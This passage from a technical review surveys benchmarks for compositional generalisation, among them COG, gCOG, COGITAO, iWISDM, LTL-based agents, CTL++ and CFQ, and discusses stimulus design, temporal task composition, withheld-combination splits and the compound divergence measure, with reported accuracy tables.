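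COG uses 112 × 112 pixel images of plain coloured shapes and letters. COGITAO uses a grid whose cells hold one of nine colours or the background, and can also render it as an ordinary image. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues keep its stimuli abstract so that failures of composition aren't confused with failures of perception. They can also run their generator forwards, from objects to answer, because the answer is a whole output grid and there are no yes/no answers to balance. iWISDM shows 3D models of everyday objects, eight from each of eight categories, and lets users substitute their own images.

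Whatever the form, an experimenter has to decide which properties may vary:

- **Viewpoint.** If "same category" trials always showed the same picture twice, a network could compare pixels without knowing what a car is. iWISDM renders objects from random angles, and two cars may be different cars.
- **Symmetry.** A solid square looks the same after a rotation or a flip, so a network that copies its input would be right. COGITAO draws from 23,000 ready-made objects and lets the experimenter restrict their symmetry, size and colouring.
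- **Position.** gCOG asks whether the product of an object's coordinates is even. For an object placed at random, it is even 75% of the time, so the generator has to choose positions to balance the answers.
- **Contact between objects.** COGITAO keeps objects apart, since two that touch could look like one.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the rendered objects, using single-frame questions such as whether an object is at the bottom left.

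### Codes against pictures

Researchers in neuroscience have long trained networks on codes, on the assumption that the brain regions that make decisions receive an abstract summary of the scene anyway. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, tested whether the choice affects how networks behave. They built 43 memory tasks with iWISDM, all of them questions about whether two objects match in category, identity or position:

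- 3 simple delayed matching tasks
- 9 n-back tasks
- 27 tasks that present two matching problems in one sequence of frames
- 4 contextual tasks, in which the first comparison determines the attribute for the second

The stimuli were images of 64 objects on natural backgrounds. For each comparison, the generator set at random, with even odds, whether the objects should match, then drew an image that met this condition while the other attributes varied. One set of networks received the images through a pretrained vision network with fixed weights. The other set received 85 numbers per frame, which gave the object's category, identity, position, rotation and size. The researchers then recruited 20 people for each of 12 of the tasks and measured how closely each network's trial-by-trial pattern of right and wrong answers correlated with theirs.

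The networks that received codes learned the tasks better, with 93–99% accuracy on new trials against 70–81% for those that received images. To compare them fairly, Bai and colleagues took versions of the code-fed networks from early in training, when their accuracy was about 80%. The image-fed networks still agreed more with people, by 0.199 on average over five network designs, and they did so in all 18 of the conditions into which the researchers divided the tasks. These are the results for one design, a recurrent network:

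| Input | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Codes | 0.183 |
| Codes expanded to the size of the image input | 0.115 |
| Expanded codes with noise added | 0 |
| Images | 0.452 |
| One half of the people against the other half | 0.787 |

The middle rows show tests of two simple explanations for why images help: they contain more numbers, or they are harder to see. Neither change to the codes made the networks more like people.

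Bai and colleagues then took a network trained on codes and froze its recurrent weights, which carry information from frame to frame. They retrained only the layers before and after on images. This hybrid reached a correlation of 0.446, almost the same as a network trained on images throughout. With random recurrent weights instead, the correlation was 0.274. With recurrent weights from an image-trained network and codes as input, it was only 0.138. The input therefore mattered much more than the kind of stimulus used to train the recurrent weights.

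They explain this by the kind of mistakes people make. People find particular pictures confusing, but in the codes every object is equally different from every other, so nothing in them would lead a network to make the same mistakes. The difference is clearest for position. When the task was only to say whether two objects were in the same position, the networks given codes showed no correlation with people. The code specifies exactly which of nine cells an object is in, whereas a person has to judge this from a picture.

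The study can't separate the effects of images from those of the vision network's earlier training. When Bai and colleagues replaced that network with a random one, accuracy on the trials that people had done fell to 52%, close to guessing, and the correlation fell to 0.025. They also trained every network on all 43 tasks, so the results concern new images of familiar objects, not new combinations of operators.

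Experimenters need pictures if they want to compare a network's errors with people's, but they have good reason to start with codes if they want to test whether a network can recombine operators. Networks given codes reach 93–99% accuracy on the training tasks, so perceptual error can explain little of their failure on new ones.

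## Combining tasks in time

The And and Switch operators are examples of logical composition, in which one decision feeds into another. In temporal composition, several decisions occur within the same period, and each can have its own answer. Lei and colleagues give the example of making coffee, a sequence of grinding, brewing and pouring. They point out that researchers had paid more attention to combining rules than to combining tasks in time, and they built iWISDM partly for this reason.

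A network that can do two tasks separately may still fail when a single trial combines them, because it has to hold one task's information while it does the other and remember which picture belongs to which task.

### Four relations between tasks

iWISDM arranges tasks in time in four ways. In these examples, each frame shows one object.

| Relation | How the tasks fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
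| Queue | One task ends before the next begins | Compare the categories in frames 1 and 2, then the locations in frames 3 and 4 |
| Overlap | The tasks share information | Compare the categories in frames 1 and 2 and the locations in frames 2 and 3 |
| Interleave | Frames for one task fall between frames for the other | Compare the categories in frames 1 and 3 and the locations in frames 2 and 4 |
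| Condition | The outcome of one task determines the next | If the categories in frames 1 and 2 match, compare the identities in frames 2 and 3, otherwise their locations |

One trial can contain several of these relations. In a 2-back task, the network compares frame 3 with frame 1 and frame 4 with frame 2, so the comparisons interleave. They also overlap, because frame 3 is both the test for frame 1 and the sample for frame 5.

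Condition belongs to both temporal and logical composition. Lei and colleagues list it among the temporal relations, but they also use a contextual decision-making task as their example of logical composition. If a network fails only on condition tasks, an experimenter can't tell from this alone whether the branching or the timing caused the failure.

### Resolving conflicts between tasks

To combine tasks in time, iWISDM first fills in each task graph separately, working backwards from the task's answer. This makes each task consistent on its own, but tasks that share a frame may need different objects in it. A second procedure, the forward pass, finds the earliest frame where the tasks merge, then goes through the frames in order and changes properties where they conflict.

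In Lei and colleagues' example, an existing task needs a desk in frame 4 and a newly added task needs a plane there. The generator keeps the desk and changes the new task to match. It then checks the operators further up the new task's graph. The operator that reads this object needs only its location, which is still the same, so nothing else has to change.

Merging would be harder if the new task compared the categories of the objects in frames 4 and 5. Suppose the generator had chosen "no" as the answer and drawn a plane in frame 4 and a desk in frame 5. If merging replaces the plane with a desk, the correct answer becomes "yes", so the generator has to change either the recorded answer or the object in frame 5. If it always changed the answer, the two objects would be independent, and with eight equally likely categories the answer would be "yes" in only one trial in eight. An experimenter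 should therefore count the answers again after merging tasks, even if the generator balanced each task beforehand.

When a frame has to be compared with two earlier frames, some combinations of answers are impossible. If frames 1 and 2 both show cars, for example, the category in frame 3 can't match one and differ from the other. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem in their 43 memory tasks, which never require comparing a frame with more than one earlier frame. The generator can therefore draw the frames in order and choose at each comparison whether the new object should match.

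### Two match tasks in three orders

Suppose task A is to say whether two objects have the same category, and task B is to say whether two objects have the same location. Each task needs two frames, so a four-frame trial can present the frames in the order AABB (a queue), ABAB (interleaved) or ABBA (nested). Bai and colleagues use all three orders, each with nine pairings of category, identity and position, which gives their 27 interleaved tasks.

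Suppose also that the network has to say at the end whether both pairs matched. If it knows the task from the start and receives one frame at a time, it must keep the following information after each frame:

| After frame | AABB | ABAB | ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Category of object 1 | Category of object 1 | Category of object 1 |
| 2 | Result of A | Category of object 1, location of object 2 | Category of object 1, location of object 2 |
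| 3 | Result of A, location of object 3 | Result of A, location of object 2 | Category of object 1, result of B |
| 4 | Final answer | Final answer | Final answer |

AABB never requires a network to store more than one feature and one result at once, while the other two orders require it to store two features after frame 2. If both tasks compared categories and there were eight categories, a stored category would take 3 bits and a result 1 bit, so the peak memory load would be 4 bits for AABB and 6 for the others.

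In Bai and colleagues' version, the network gives each answer as soon as a pair is complete, at frames 2 and 4 for AABB and at frames 3 and 4 for the other orders. It therefore has no results to store, and the comparison is between one feature and two.

ABAB and ABBA require equal storage, but the network uses the older item first in ABAB and the newer one first in ABBA. ABBA also requires it to keep the category of object 1 until frame 4, one frame longer than ABAB does.

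This analysis fits recurrent networks, which must carry everything forward in a fixed-size state. A transformer that can look back at all four frames doesn't need to do this, so for it the three orders differ mainly in which frames it has to compare.

### Withholding an order

Experimenters can withhold one of the orders from training to test whether a network has learned a general rule about time. The test measures different things depending on which order they withhold.

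If the network trains on AABB and ABAB and then fails on ABBA, the number of stored features can't explain the failure, because ABAB already required two. The cause could be the new rule for using them or the longer wait for object 1. To check whether the network can handle the longer wait, the training set should also include single match tasks with two frames between the objects.

Training only on AABB and testing on ABAB gives a much less clear result. The network has never had to keep two features at once, so it may have learned to overwrite the old one when a new one arrives. A failure could then reflect memory load rather than a missing temporal rule. Adding 2-back tasks to the training set would help separate these explanations, because those tasks require storing two features. If AABB is withheld instead, overload is unlikely to explain a failure, because AABB requires less memory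 than the orders in training.

Each of the three orders also compares different pairs of frames from the other two. AABB compares frame 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, ABAB compares 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and ABBA compares 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Withholding ABBA therefore removes two comparisons from training unless other tasks include them. Bai and colleagues' task set would include both, since its 1-back tasks compare frames 2 and 3 and its 3-back tasks compare frames 1 and 4.

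The study doesn't include this test, and its way of identifying tasks would have ruled it out. Each network received an arbitrary number identifying the task, and a network can't infer what an unused number means. To test a withheld order, the experimenter has to describe it in familiar parts, for instance as "compare frame 3 with frame 2, then frame 4 with frame 1".

A test of the temporal rule should give the whole description before the first frame. Bai and colleagues instead gave an instruction with every frame, such as to compare the position with the one in the first image, both to people in practice trials and to the pretrained models they tested. A network given these instructions no longer has to work out at frame 3 which stored item it needs.

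### Memory and distractors in COG

In 2018, Yang and colleagues, who designed COG, varied its settings for distractors, memory duration and number of images to measure how such demands affect a network. They made the standard setting easy, with four images, one distractor and a maximum memory duration of three frames, partly because they had to train thousands of networks and partly so that the networks could reach high accuracy. Their best network reached 93.7% accuracy on this setting.

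The results for each harder setting come from the best of 50 to 80 trained network configurations. Accuracy dropped substantially with more distractors. When there were many distractors, it also dropped as the memory duration grew. Doubling the number of images had no clear effect.

They concluded that the network had difficulty filtering out many distractors while maintaining its memory, and that its solution didn't depend on sequence length. The memory analysis above suggests the same about length, because a network that answers as it goes never has to store more than one feature, even in a queue of ten match tasks that takes 20 frames.

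The memory setting is a maximum, and Yang and colleagues calculate that the expected duration is a third of it. The longest setting they propose, seven frames, therefore gives an average of just over two. Small differences between settings could be due to chance, since 50 networks with identical settings averaged 90.6% on the standard version with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The results come from a recurrent network trained from scratch, so they show which settings make COG harder for that design but are weak evidence about current models. Yang and colleagues proposed the hardest version, with eight images, up to ten distractors and a maximum memory of seven frames, as a benchmark for stronger networks.

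### Linear temporal logic

Frame orders are one way to specify a temporal rule. The other main way is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of events, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- **X p** ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- **p U q** ("until"): q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.
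- **F p** ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- **G p** ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.

"Until" is enough to define the last two. "Eventually p" means that something trivially true holds until p does, and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give an example from a grid of coloured squares, which reads in this notation:

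$$\mathsf{F}(\text{red} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{green}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{blue}$$

The agent, a program that moves around the grid, must reach a red square and then a green one without ever touching a blue one. In the temporal logic formula for this task, the F ("eventually") for green is nested inside the F for red, so a green square counts only from the moment the agent reaches red.

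As in COG, the rule that describes the task also determines whether the agent succeeded. At each step, detectors identify which statements are true, such as "the agent is on red". The agent learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and −1 for breaking it. Experimenters can sample a new formula for every attempt.

Under this reward rule, the formula above has a flaw. Touching blue breaks it at once, but no finite number of steps proves that the agent will never touch blue. The agent can therefore earn the penalty but not the reward. An experimenter can fix this with "until":

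$$\neg\text{blue} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{red} \wedge (\neg\text{blue} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{green}))$$

The agent now has to avoid blue only until it has visited red and then green, and the task ends there.

### Agents on unseen formulas

To follow a formula, an agent has to know which parts it has already completed. Vaezipoor and colleagues use a procedure called progression, which rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. Once the agent reaches red, "eventually red and then green" becomes "eventually green". They prove that an agent given its current situation and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers everything that has happened.

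An agent can't always treat a sequence as separate tasks. In one experiment, two rooms each contain a blue square, and one also has a red square while the other has a green one. The doors lock behind the agent. If the task is to reach blue and then green, an agent that considers only the first goal may enter the room with the red square and get stuck. When tasks were equally likely to end in red or green, such an agent succeeded half the time, while an agent that read the whole task formula always chose the correct room.

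Vaezipoor and colleagues tested their agents on sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks, each specified by a formula, and found that the agents could solve formulas not seen in training. Agents that read the whole remaining formula received more reward than agents that pursued one goal at a time. Agents generalised better when they processed the formula as a graph than when they read it as a sequence of symbols. Pretraining on formulas alone, before training in the final environment, reduced the experience agents needed in it.

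*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) extended this to tasks that never end, such as moving back and forth between a blue and a green region forever. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that tracks progress through the task. The program then lists the ways to succeed as sequences of things to reach and things to avoid. For the formula with "until" above, the sequence is to reach red while avoiding blue, then to reach green while avoiding blue.

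Jackermeier and Abate train the agent on such sequences rather than on formulas. When the agent receives a new formula, the program works out the possible sequences and the agent follows the one it estimates will go best. For example, if the task is to reach either green or yellow without touching blue, and blue lies close to the path to green, the agent should go to yellow. They report that their agents satisfied a wide range of unseen formulas, for finite and endless tasks, and did so more often and more efficiently than agents trained by earlier methods.

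Later work uses harder test formulas and more elaborate networks. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) uses eight formulas from earlier work and adds eight with longer sequences of goals and more things to avoid. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) give the agent a sequence of logical conditions and an attention mechanism for taking future goals into account. They report better performance than existing methods.

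An unseen formula may not be a new combination for the network. In *DeepLTL*, the automaton does part of the recombining by translating the new formula into the kind of sequence the agent trained on. A high score is good evidence that the whole system can handle new formulas. But to test whether the network itself recombines parts, an experimenter would have to withhold particular sequences from training, such as every one in which the agent reaches green while avoiding blue.

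LTL allows a much wider range of temporal rules than fixed frame orders do. In one of Vaezipoor and colleagues' examples, the agent must open a window and switch on a fan, in any order and at any time before turning on the stove. Formulas can also specify things to avoid and can nest to any depth, so an experimenter can test productivity by sampling longer ones.

Because progression and automata keep track of the task's history for the agent, these experiments can't measure the memory load that separates AABB from ABAB. An agent that understands the formula may still fail because it can't steer well. LTL can express that an object is a car, but it can't directly express that two objects share a category. A rule that the objects in frames 1 and 3 share a category must be written as "a car now and a car two steps later, or a plane now and a plane two steps later", and so on for all eight categories.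 The same rule for 64 object identities has 64 parts.

### Tasks as sequences of epochs

Neuroscientists who train recurrent networks on laboratory tasks often divide a trial into epochs, such as fixation, stimulus, delay and response. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) formalises this division. Each epoch has its own rules for the network's inputs and target outputs, and a task is a set of rules for moving from one epoch to the next. Different tasks can therefore be built from the same epochs in different sequences.

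They built a system with two components. One works out which epoch the trial is in. The other is a recurrent network with a separate set of weights for each epoch, which the first component switches on and off. They trained it on three tasks, one after another, and then introduced a fourth:

| Task | Sequence of epochs | Role |
|---|---|---|
| M'Pro | Fixation, stimulus, response towards the remembered direction | Training |
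| M'Anti | Fixation, stimulus, response in the opposite direction | Training |
| MemoryPro | Fixation, stimulus, delay, response towards the remembered direction | Training |
| MemoryAnti | Fixation, stimulus, delay, response in the opposite direction | New task |

For the new task, the recurrent network stayed frozen and only the component that tracks epochs learned. The system reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials. Three comparison systems, which could change all their weights, reached 53%, 56% and 64% after 512 trials.

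The system saw examples of the new task with the correct responses, so the experiment measures how quickly it can learn a new sequence of familiar epochs, not whether it can perform one without examples. Shan and colleagues also built the assumption of shared epochs into their system but not into the others. The result is therefore evidence that this assumption helps when tasks do share epochs, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network would discover the shared epochs.

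A task can also be divided into epochs in more than one way. Shan and colleagues treat responding towards a remembered direction and responding away from it as two epochs, because the correct response depends on the stimulus differently in each. They acknowledge that a single epoch could instead cover any movement in a given direction. They treat fixation and delay as the same epoch, since the network receives the same input and should produce the same output in both.

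The three orders of tasks A and B also fit this description, since each consists of the same four epochs (sample A, test A, sample B and test B) in a different sequence. But separate weights for each epoch don't remove the memory problem. In AABB, the first object's category is no longer needed when sample B appears, so training doesn't teach the weights for that epoch to preserve it. In ABAB, the same weights have to encode the new location while preserving the old category.

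## Choosing which combinations to withhold from training

What an experimenter withholds determines what the test score measures. A test can change only the pictures, pair an operator with an object it has never gone with, join familiar operators in a new graph, or use larger graphs than any in training. In the worked suite of 32 tasks, the splits could look like this:

| What is new at test | Training | Test |
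|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | All 32 tasks, with small shapes | The same tasks, with large shapes |
| A pairing of operator and object | Red objects only in tasks that test shape alone | Colour tasks with red objects |
| The task graph, at a familiar size | 31 tasks | "Same colour And different shape" |
| The size of the graph | All 32 tasks | Nested tasks, such as "(same colour And same shape) Or different colour" |

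Changing only the stimulus is a useful control, though it doesn't test recombination. For example, it can help check whether a network fails on deeper gCOG trees only because they involve more objects.

### New stimuli for familiar tasks

In their 2024 gCOG experiments, Ito and colleagues trained six kinds of network on single operators with one to five distractors in the grid, then tested them with 10, 20, 30 and 40 distractors. All six reached over 94% accuracy on the training tasks, but only two performed well on the more crowded grids. Both use cross-attention, in which the network's encoding of the instruction selects which parts of the grid to read. One of them, modelled on the Perceiver architecture, gathers information from the instruction and the grid into a separate set of internal units. Most of the others generalised to 10 distractors to some degree but did much worse with 20.

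These networks were small. The transformers had one layer with one attention head, and each network trained on about 54 million trials. When Ito and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with up to four layers and eight heads, adding layers also improved performance with many distractors, so cross-attention isn't the only solution.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues ran five tests of this kind on COGITAO, in results from 2026. In each, a network learned one transformation, such as moving every object up by a cell, and the test grids differed from the training grids in some other way. They used four models of about 1.2 million parameters each:

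- a plain transformer
- a grid transformer, which also receives each cell's row, column and object
- a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and learns when to stop
- LLaDA, a language-model design that starts with a hidden output and fills it in over 32 steps

Each model trained on 100,000 examples. The scores below are averages over five transformations with three random seeds each. Each table entry gives the ID score, then the OOD score, both as the percentage of output grids with every cell right.

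| New at test | Plain | Grid | Looped | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: 3–4 objects instead of 1–2 | 98.4 / 78.9 | 99.3 / 90.1 | 93.8 / 85.5 | 99.5 / 90.1 |
| G2: grids of 16–20 cells a side instead of 10–15 | 82.0 / 2.1 | 98.0 / 77.0 | 92.6 / 54.9 | 98.5 / 62.4 |
| G3: objects of 6–10 cells a side instead of 1–5 | 57.6 / 22.5 | 85.0 / 26.6 | 92.0 / 27.2 | 82.4 / 26.8 |
| G4: asymmetric, multicoloured objects instead of symmetric, single-coloured ones | 46.2 / 21.8 | 86.9 / 19.0 | 86.8 / 37.5 | 81.3 / 32.0 |
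| G5: all of these together | 72.5 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 0.2 | 80.7 / 8.9 | 70.0 / 10.1 |

The plain transformer collapsed on larger grids, probably because it learns a separate code for each input position, and the positions beyond the training grids had held only padding. The grid transformer, which computes its position codes from the row and column with a fixed formula, kept most of its accuracy.

G4 is harder to interpret because a network can get some of the symmetric training objects right by copying them. COGITAO's objects have several kinds of symmetry, so other training examples do demonstrate the rule, but there are fewer than 100,000 of these.

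### New pairings of operator and object

To test new pairings, the experimenter lists all combinations of operator and object and withholds some, making sure that every operator and object still appears in training. In gCOG, a network might train on "does a blue 'a' exist?" and "get the location of the red 'b'", then be asked whether a red "b" exists.

Ito and colleagues trained their six networks on about 48 million trials of this kind. All of them scored above 78% on the withheld pairings, where chance is 33.1%, and the two with cross-attention scored above 97%. This was a fairly easy test because each question had a familiar form, and the networks only had to substitute a familiar object into it.

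### New graphs of a familiar size

A harder test is to withhold whole arrangements of operators. The experimenter chooses some graphs to withhold and checks that the remaining graphs still contain every operator found in the withheld ones, preferably in the same positions.

For gCOG, Ito and colleagues trained networks on single operators and on some of the trees with one conditional (depth 3), then tested them on other depth-3 trees whose operators had all appeared in training. The Perceiver-like network did best, scoring 75.4% on new grids for trained trees (ID) and 65.7% on withheld trees (OOD). The other cross-attention network came second on trained trees, with 59.2%, and a simple recurrent network came second on withheld trees, with 54.1%.

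All six networks had reached more than 98% on the training trials, so they had partly memorised them. The Perceiver-like network got 24.6% of new trials wrong even on trained trees, and 34.3% on withheld trees. Most of its errors on withheld trees therefore have little to do with recombination. Ito and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each network, so it is unclear how much of the difference is chance.

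In 2018, Yang and colleagues withheld each of COG's 44 tasks in turn. For each withheld task, they trained ten networks on the other 43 and reported the best of the ten scores, which overstates how well a typical network does. The average was 85.4% on withheld tasks, compared with 95.7% on trained tasks and 26.7% for chance. The best networks closed about 85% of the gap between chance and accuracy on trained tasks.

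COG's definition of a task probably made it easier to generalise to withheld tasks. Yang and colleagues treat colour and shape versions as different tasks, so a withheld colour task could have a shape version among the other 43. They also looked at the average activity of the network's control unit during six tasks, and found that changing a task from shape to colour shifted this activity in the same direction each time. A network that represents tasks this way could work out a withheld colour task from its shape version.

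COGITAO gave far worse results. Each experiment uses three transformations, such as "translate up", "rotate" and "mirror horizontally". These give 3 single-step tasks and, if a transformation may follow itself, 9 ordered pairs. The network receives each task as a code that lists its transformations in order.

- In C1, it trains on the single steps and all but one or two of the pairs, which makes at most 11 tasks.
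- In C2, it trains only on the pairs, which makes at most 8 tasks.
- In C3, it trains on all the single steps and pairs, which makes at most 12 tasks, and the test uses sequences of three transformations.

In C1 and C2, the test uses the withheld pair, which in one experiment is "translate up" with "rotate", in either order. Each transformation still appears in both positions during training, because it also occurs before and after "mirror".

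| Test | Plain | Grid | Looped | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: withheld pair, after training on single steps and pairs | 16.5 / 0.0 | 59.8 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 0.1 | 44.9 / 0.0 |
| C2: withheld pair, after training on pairs only | 17.8 / 0.0 | 68.5 / 0.0 | 79.0 / 0.1 | 46.2 / 0.0 |
| C3: three steps, after training on one and two | 29.4 / 4.0 | 63.3 / 8.3 | 82.0 / 7.2 | 84.1 / 7.8 |

These are again averages over five sets of transformations and three seeds each. To check whether more training would help, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained the grid transformer on up to a million examples in one C1 experiment, but its score on the withheld pair never exceeded 0.1%. Models with up to 25 million parameters did no better than small ones.

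The networks still got 92–94% of the cells right in those longer C1 runs, mainly because most of a grid is empty background. On the cells that matter for the objects, accuracy was 29–46%. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also counted how often the output exactly matched what a trained task would have produced from the same grid. This happened 73% of the time in the run with a million examples, so that network was usually carrying out a trained task when given a new code. It happened 0–17% of the time in the other three runs, so it explains only some of the failures.

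The choice of operators matters too. In a repeat of C1 using only translations, which networks learn easily, the grid transformer scored between 30% and 51% on withheld combinations.

Several differences could explain why COG's networks reached 85% on withheld tasks and COGITAO's scored close to zero. COG's networks trained on 43 tasks, compared with 11 or fewer for COGITAO's. Their answers were single words or positions, so a partly correct procedure could still earn points, whereas a COGITAO network has to get all 400 cells of a 20 × 20 grid right. Yang and colleagues also reported the best of ten networks instead of an average. Separating these causes would require varying them one at a time within a single suite.

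### Deeper graphs

To test productivity, the experimenter trains a network on every graph up to some size and tests it on larger ones. Ito and colleagues trained their networks on about 60 million gCOG trials with trees of depth 1 and 3, then tested them on depths 5 and 7. Every network scored at or below chance. Adding layers and attention heads made no difference, although it had improved performance on the other gCOG splits.

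Ito and colleagues suggest that a new tree of familiar depth only requires the network to put different operators into a known structure, whereas a deeper tree requires it to work out a new structure. A simpler explanation is that the longer instructions put some words at positions the network has never used. The researchers tested this in part by replacing the transformers' absolute position codes with relative ones, which encode how far apart two items are and had helped with longer inputs in other studies, but the networks still failed. Crowded grids can't be the whole explanation either, at least for the two cross-attention networks, which had handled 40 distractors well.

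COGITAO's C3 scores are also very low, at 8.3% or less, but they are higher than its scores on the withheld pairs in C1 and C2, so longer combinations are not always harder than new ones of a familiar length. This may be because C3's training set includes every pair. It could also be because some three-step tasks have the same effect as a shorter trained one, since mirroring an object twice restores it.

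COGITAO's instruction format adds a difficulty. The task code always has four slots, and unused slots hold an "identity" token, which means no change. C3's training tasks have at most two steps, so some slots held only "identity" throughout training, and one of them held a real transformation for the first time at test. An experimenter could remove this obstacle by putting the identity tokens in random places, so that "up, rotate" sometimes appears as "up, identity, rotate, identity" and every slot holds every transformation during training.

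### Measuring how new the combinations are

Experimenters who choose splits by hand can misjudge how new their test tasks are, since a task can be new as a whole and still consist almost entirely of familiar combinations. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure this newness in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call a dataset's basic elements atoms and the combinations of them compounds. They argue that a good split has nearly the same atom frequencies in training and test, and compound frequencies that differ as much as possible.

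The Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) dataset was built to test compositional generalisation. It contains 239,357 questions, such as whether one person's spouse produced a certain film, and the network has to translate each into a database query. A program generates the questions from 443 rules and records which rules it used for each. The rules are the atoms, and the compounds are subgraphs that show how the rules fit together. In a suite of task graphs, the natural atoms would be operators and the natural compounds would be pieces of the graphs.

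To compare two sets of frequencies, Keysers and colleagues raise each item's training share and test share to powers that add up to 1, multiply the two results, and add up the products over all items:

$$C_a = \sum_k v_k^{\,a} \times w_k^{\,1-a}$$

Here *vₖ* is the share of item *k* in the training set and *wₖ* its share in the test set. The sum, called the Chernoff coefficient, is 1 if the two sets have identical frequencies and 0 if they have nothing in common. The atom divergence and compound divergence are

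$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}) \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds})$$

Suppose an experimenter uses four tasks from the worked suite and treats each pair of tests as a compound:

| Task | Share of training | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour And same shape | 45% | 0% |
| Different colour And different shape | 45% | 0% |
| Same colour And different shape | 5% | 50% |
| Different colour And same shape | 5% | 50% |

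Each of the four tests appears in half the training tasks and half the test tasks, so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is

$$D_C = 1 - 2 \times 0.05^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9} \approx 0.21$$

If the experimenter removes the last two tasks from training altogether, the compound divergence rises to 1. Keysers and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.1 to make the measure very sensitive to whether a compound occurs in training at all. With an exponent of 0.5, the split in the table would score 0.68, as though the test pairs were mostly new, although a network could have practised them thousands of times.

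In a suite this small, raising the divergence to 1 would mean that "same" always goes with "same" in training and "different" with "different", even if the atoms are matched. A network could then ignore half of every instruction and still get every training answer right.

For real datasets, a program searches for the split. It starts with an empty training set and an empty test set and adds one example at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to the target values. It sometimes removes an example again, so that an early choice doesn't trap it, and it makes some choices at random, so each run gives a different split. Keysers and colleagues kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and pushed the compound divergence as high as possible. They also calculated the divergences of several splits of a more traditional kind:

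| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Question patterns at test absent from training | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Longer questions at test | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Maximum compound divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 |

By this measure, withholding whole question patterns hardly differs from a random split, because nearly every part of each withheld pattern also occurs in other questions.

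The CFQ experiments used three kinds of network, trained from scratch on about 96,000 questions, with five runs per experiment. On random splits the networks got 97–99% of test queries right, but on the three splits with maximum divergence they averaged 15–19%. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length explained only 11–22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, when asked who "executive produced and edited" certain films, the best network ignored "executive produced". These networks date from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do with CFQ, but they show that compound divergence predicts difficulty for networks trained from scratch.

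Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *\*-CFQ*, tested whether more data would remove the problem. They generated versions of the dataset up to 41 times as large and trained transformers of a fixed size on 10,000 to almost 900,000 questions. Even with the largest training set, a split with a moderate compound divergence of 0.2 gave about ten times as many errors as a random split. But extra data kept improving scores on the divergent splits after the random-split scores had levelled off. Experimenters should therefore report the amount of training data as well as the split, since a network's score on a divergent split depends on both.

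They also added rules to the language, some that only supplied new vocabulary and others that allowed new sentence structures. The structural rules caused more errors, although the vocabulary rules created many more possible questions. This fits the gCOG results, where networks handled a new object in a familiar question better than a new tree.

### Splitting the functions into groups

*CTL++* (2022), by Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, is a much simpler suite that makes it easier to see why networks fail on new combinations. It uses eight symbols and a set of functions, each a lookup table that gives each symbol a different output from the same eight. A task applies several functions in a row. For example, given "d a b 3", the network should look up 3 in table b, look up the result in table a, look up that result in table d, and output the final symbol. A random guess is right 12.5% of the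 time.

The experimenter divides the functions into two groups and controls which can follow which. In variant A, consecutive functions in training always come from different groups, and the test uses chains from a single group. Variant R reverses this. Both training sets also contain every function on its own. Csordás and colleagues trained each network 25 times:

| Network | Trained combinations | Variant A, new combinations | Variant R, new combinations |
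|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network reading in both directions | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 100% | 21% | 75% |
| Neural data router | 100% | 34% | 75% |

The neural data router, a modified transformer, handles longer chains of such functions perfectly but still failed here. Doing well on productivity therefore doesn't guarantee systematicity.

The averages for variant R hide large differences between runs. Only 20% of the transformers and 32% of the routers got more than 95% right. At a 20% success rate, an experimenter who trained three networks would see all three fall short about half the time.

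Csordás and colleagues could trace the cause because the suite is so small. They compared the network's internal code for each symbol after each function. In a failed router, each group of functions produced its own code for the symbol 6. In variant R, each group had received only its own code during training, so when a chain crossed from one group to the other, the second function got a code it had never learned to process. Successful networks had a single code for each symbol.

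In a third variant, Csordás and colleagues measured how much overlap a network needs between groups of functions. Training keeps two sets of functions apart, except for some shared functions that receive inputs from both. To reach 100% accuracy, the router needed 16 of the 32 functions to be shared, and each shared function had to receive six of the eight symbols from both sets. They call this an unrealistic amount of overlap for real-world problems, where functions are more complicated and take several inputs.

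CTL++ also shows a limit of compound divergence. If adjacent pairs of functions count as compounds, variants A and R both have the highest possible divergence, since no pair in the test chains occurs in training. Yet the transformer averaged 21% on one and 75% on the other. Divergence is a good guide to difficulty among splits of one dataset, but difficulty also depends on the pattern of withheld combinations.

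### Controlling the distance from training

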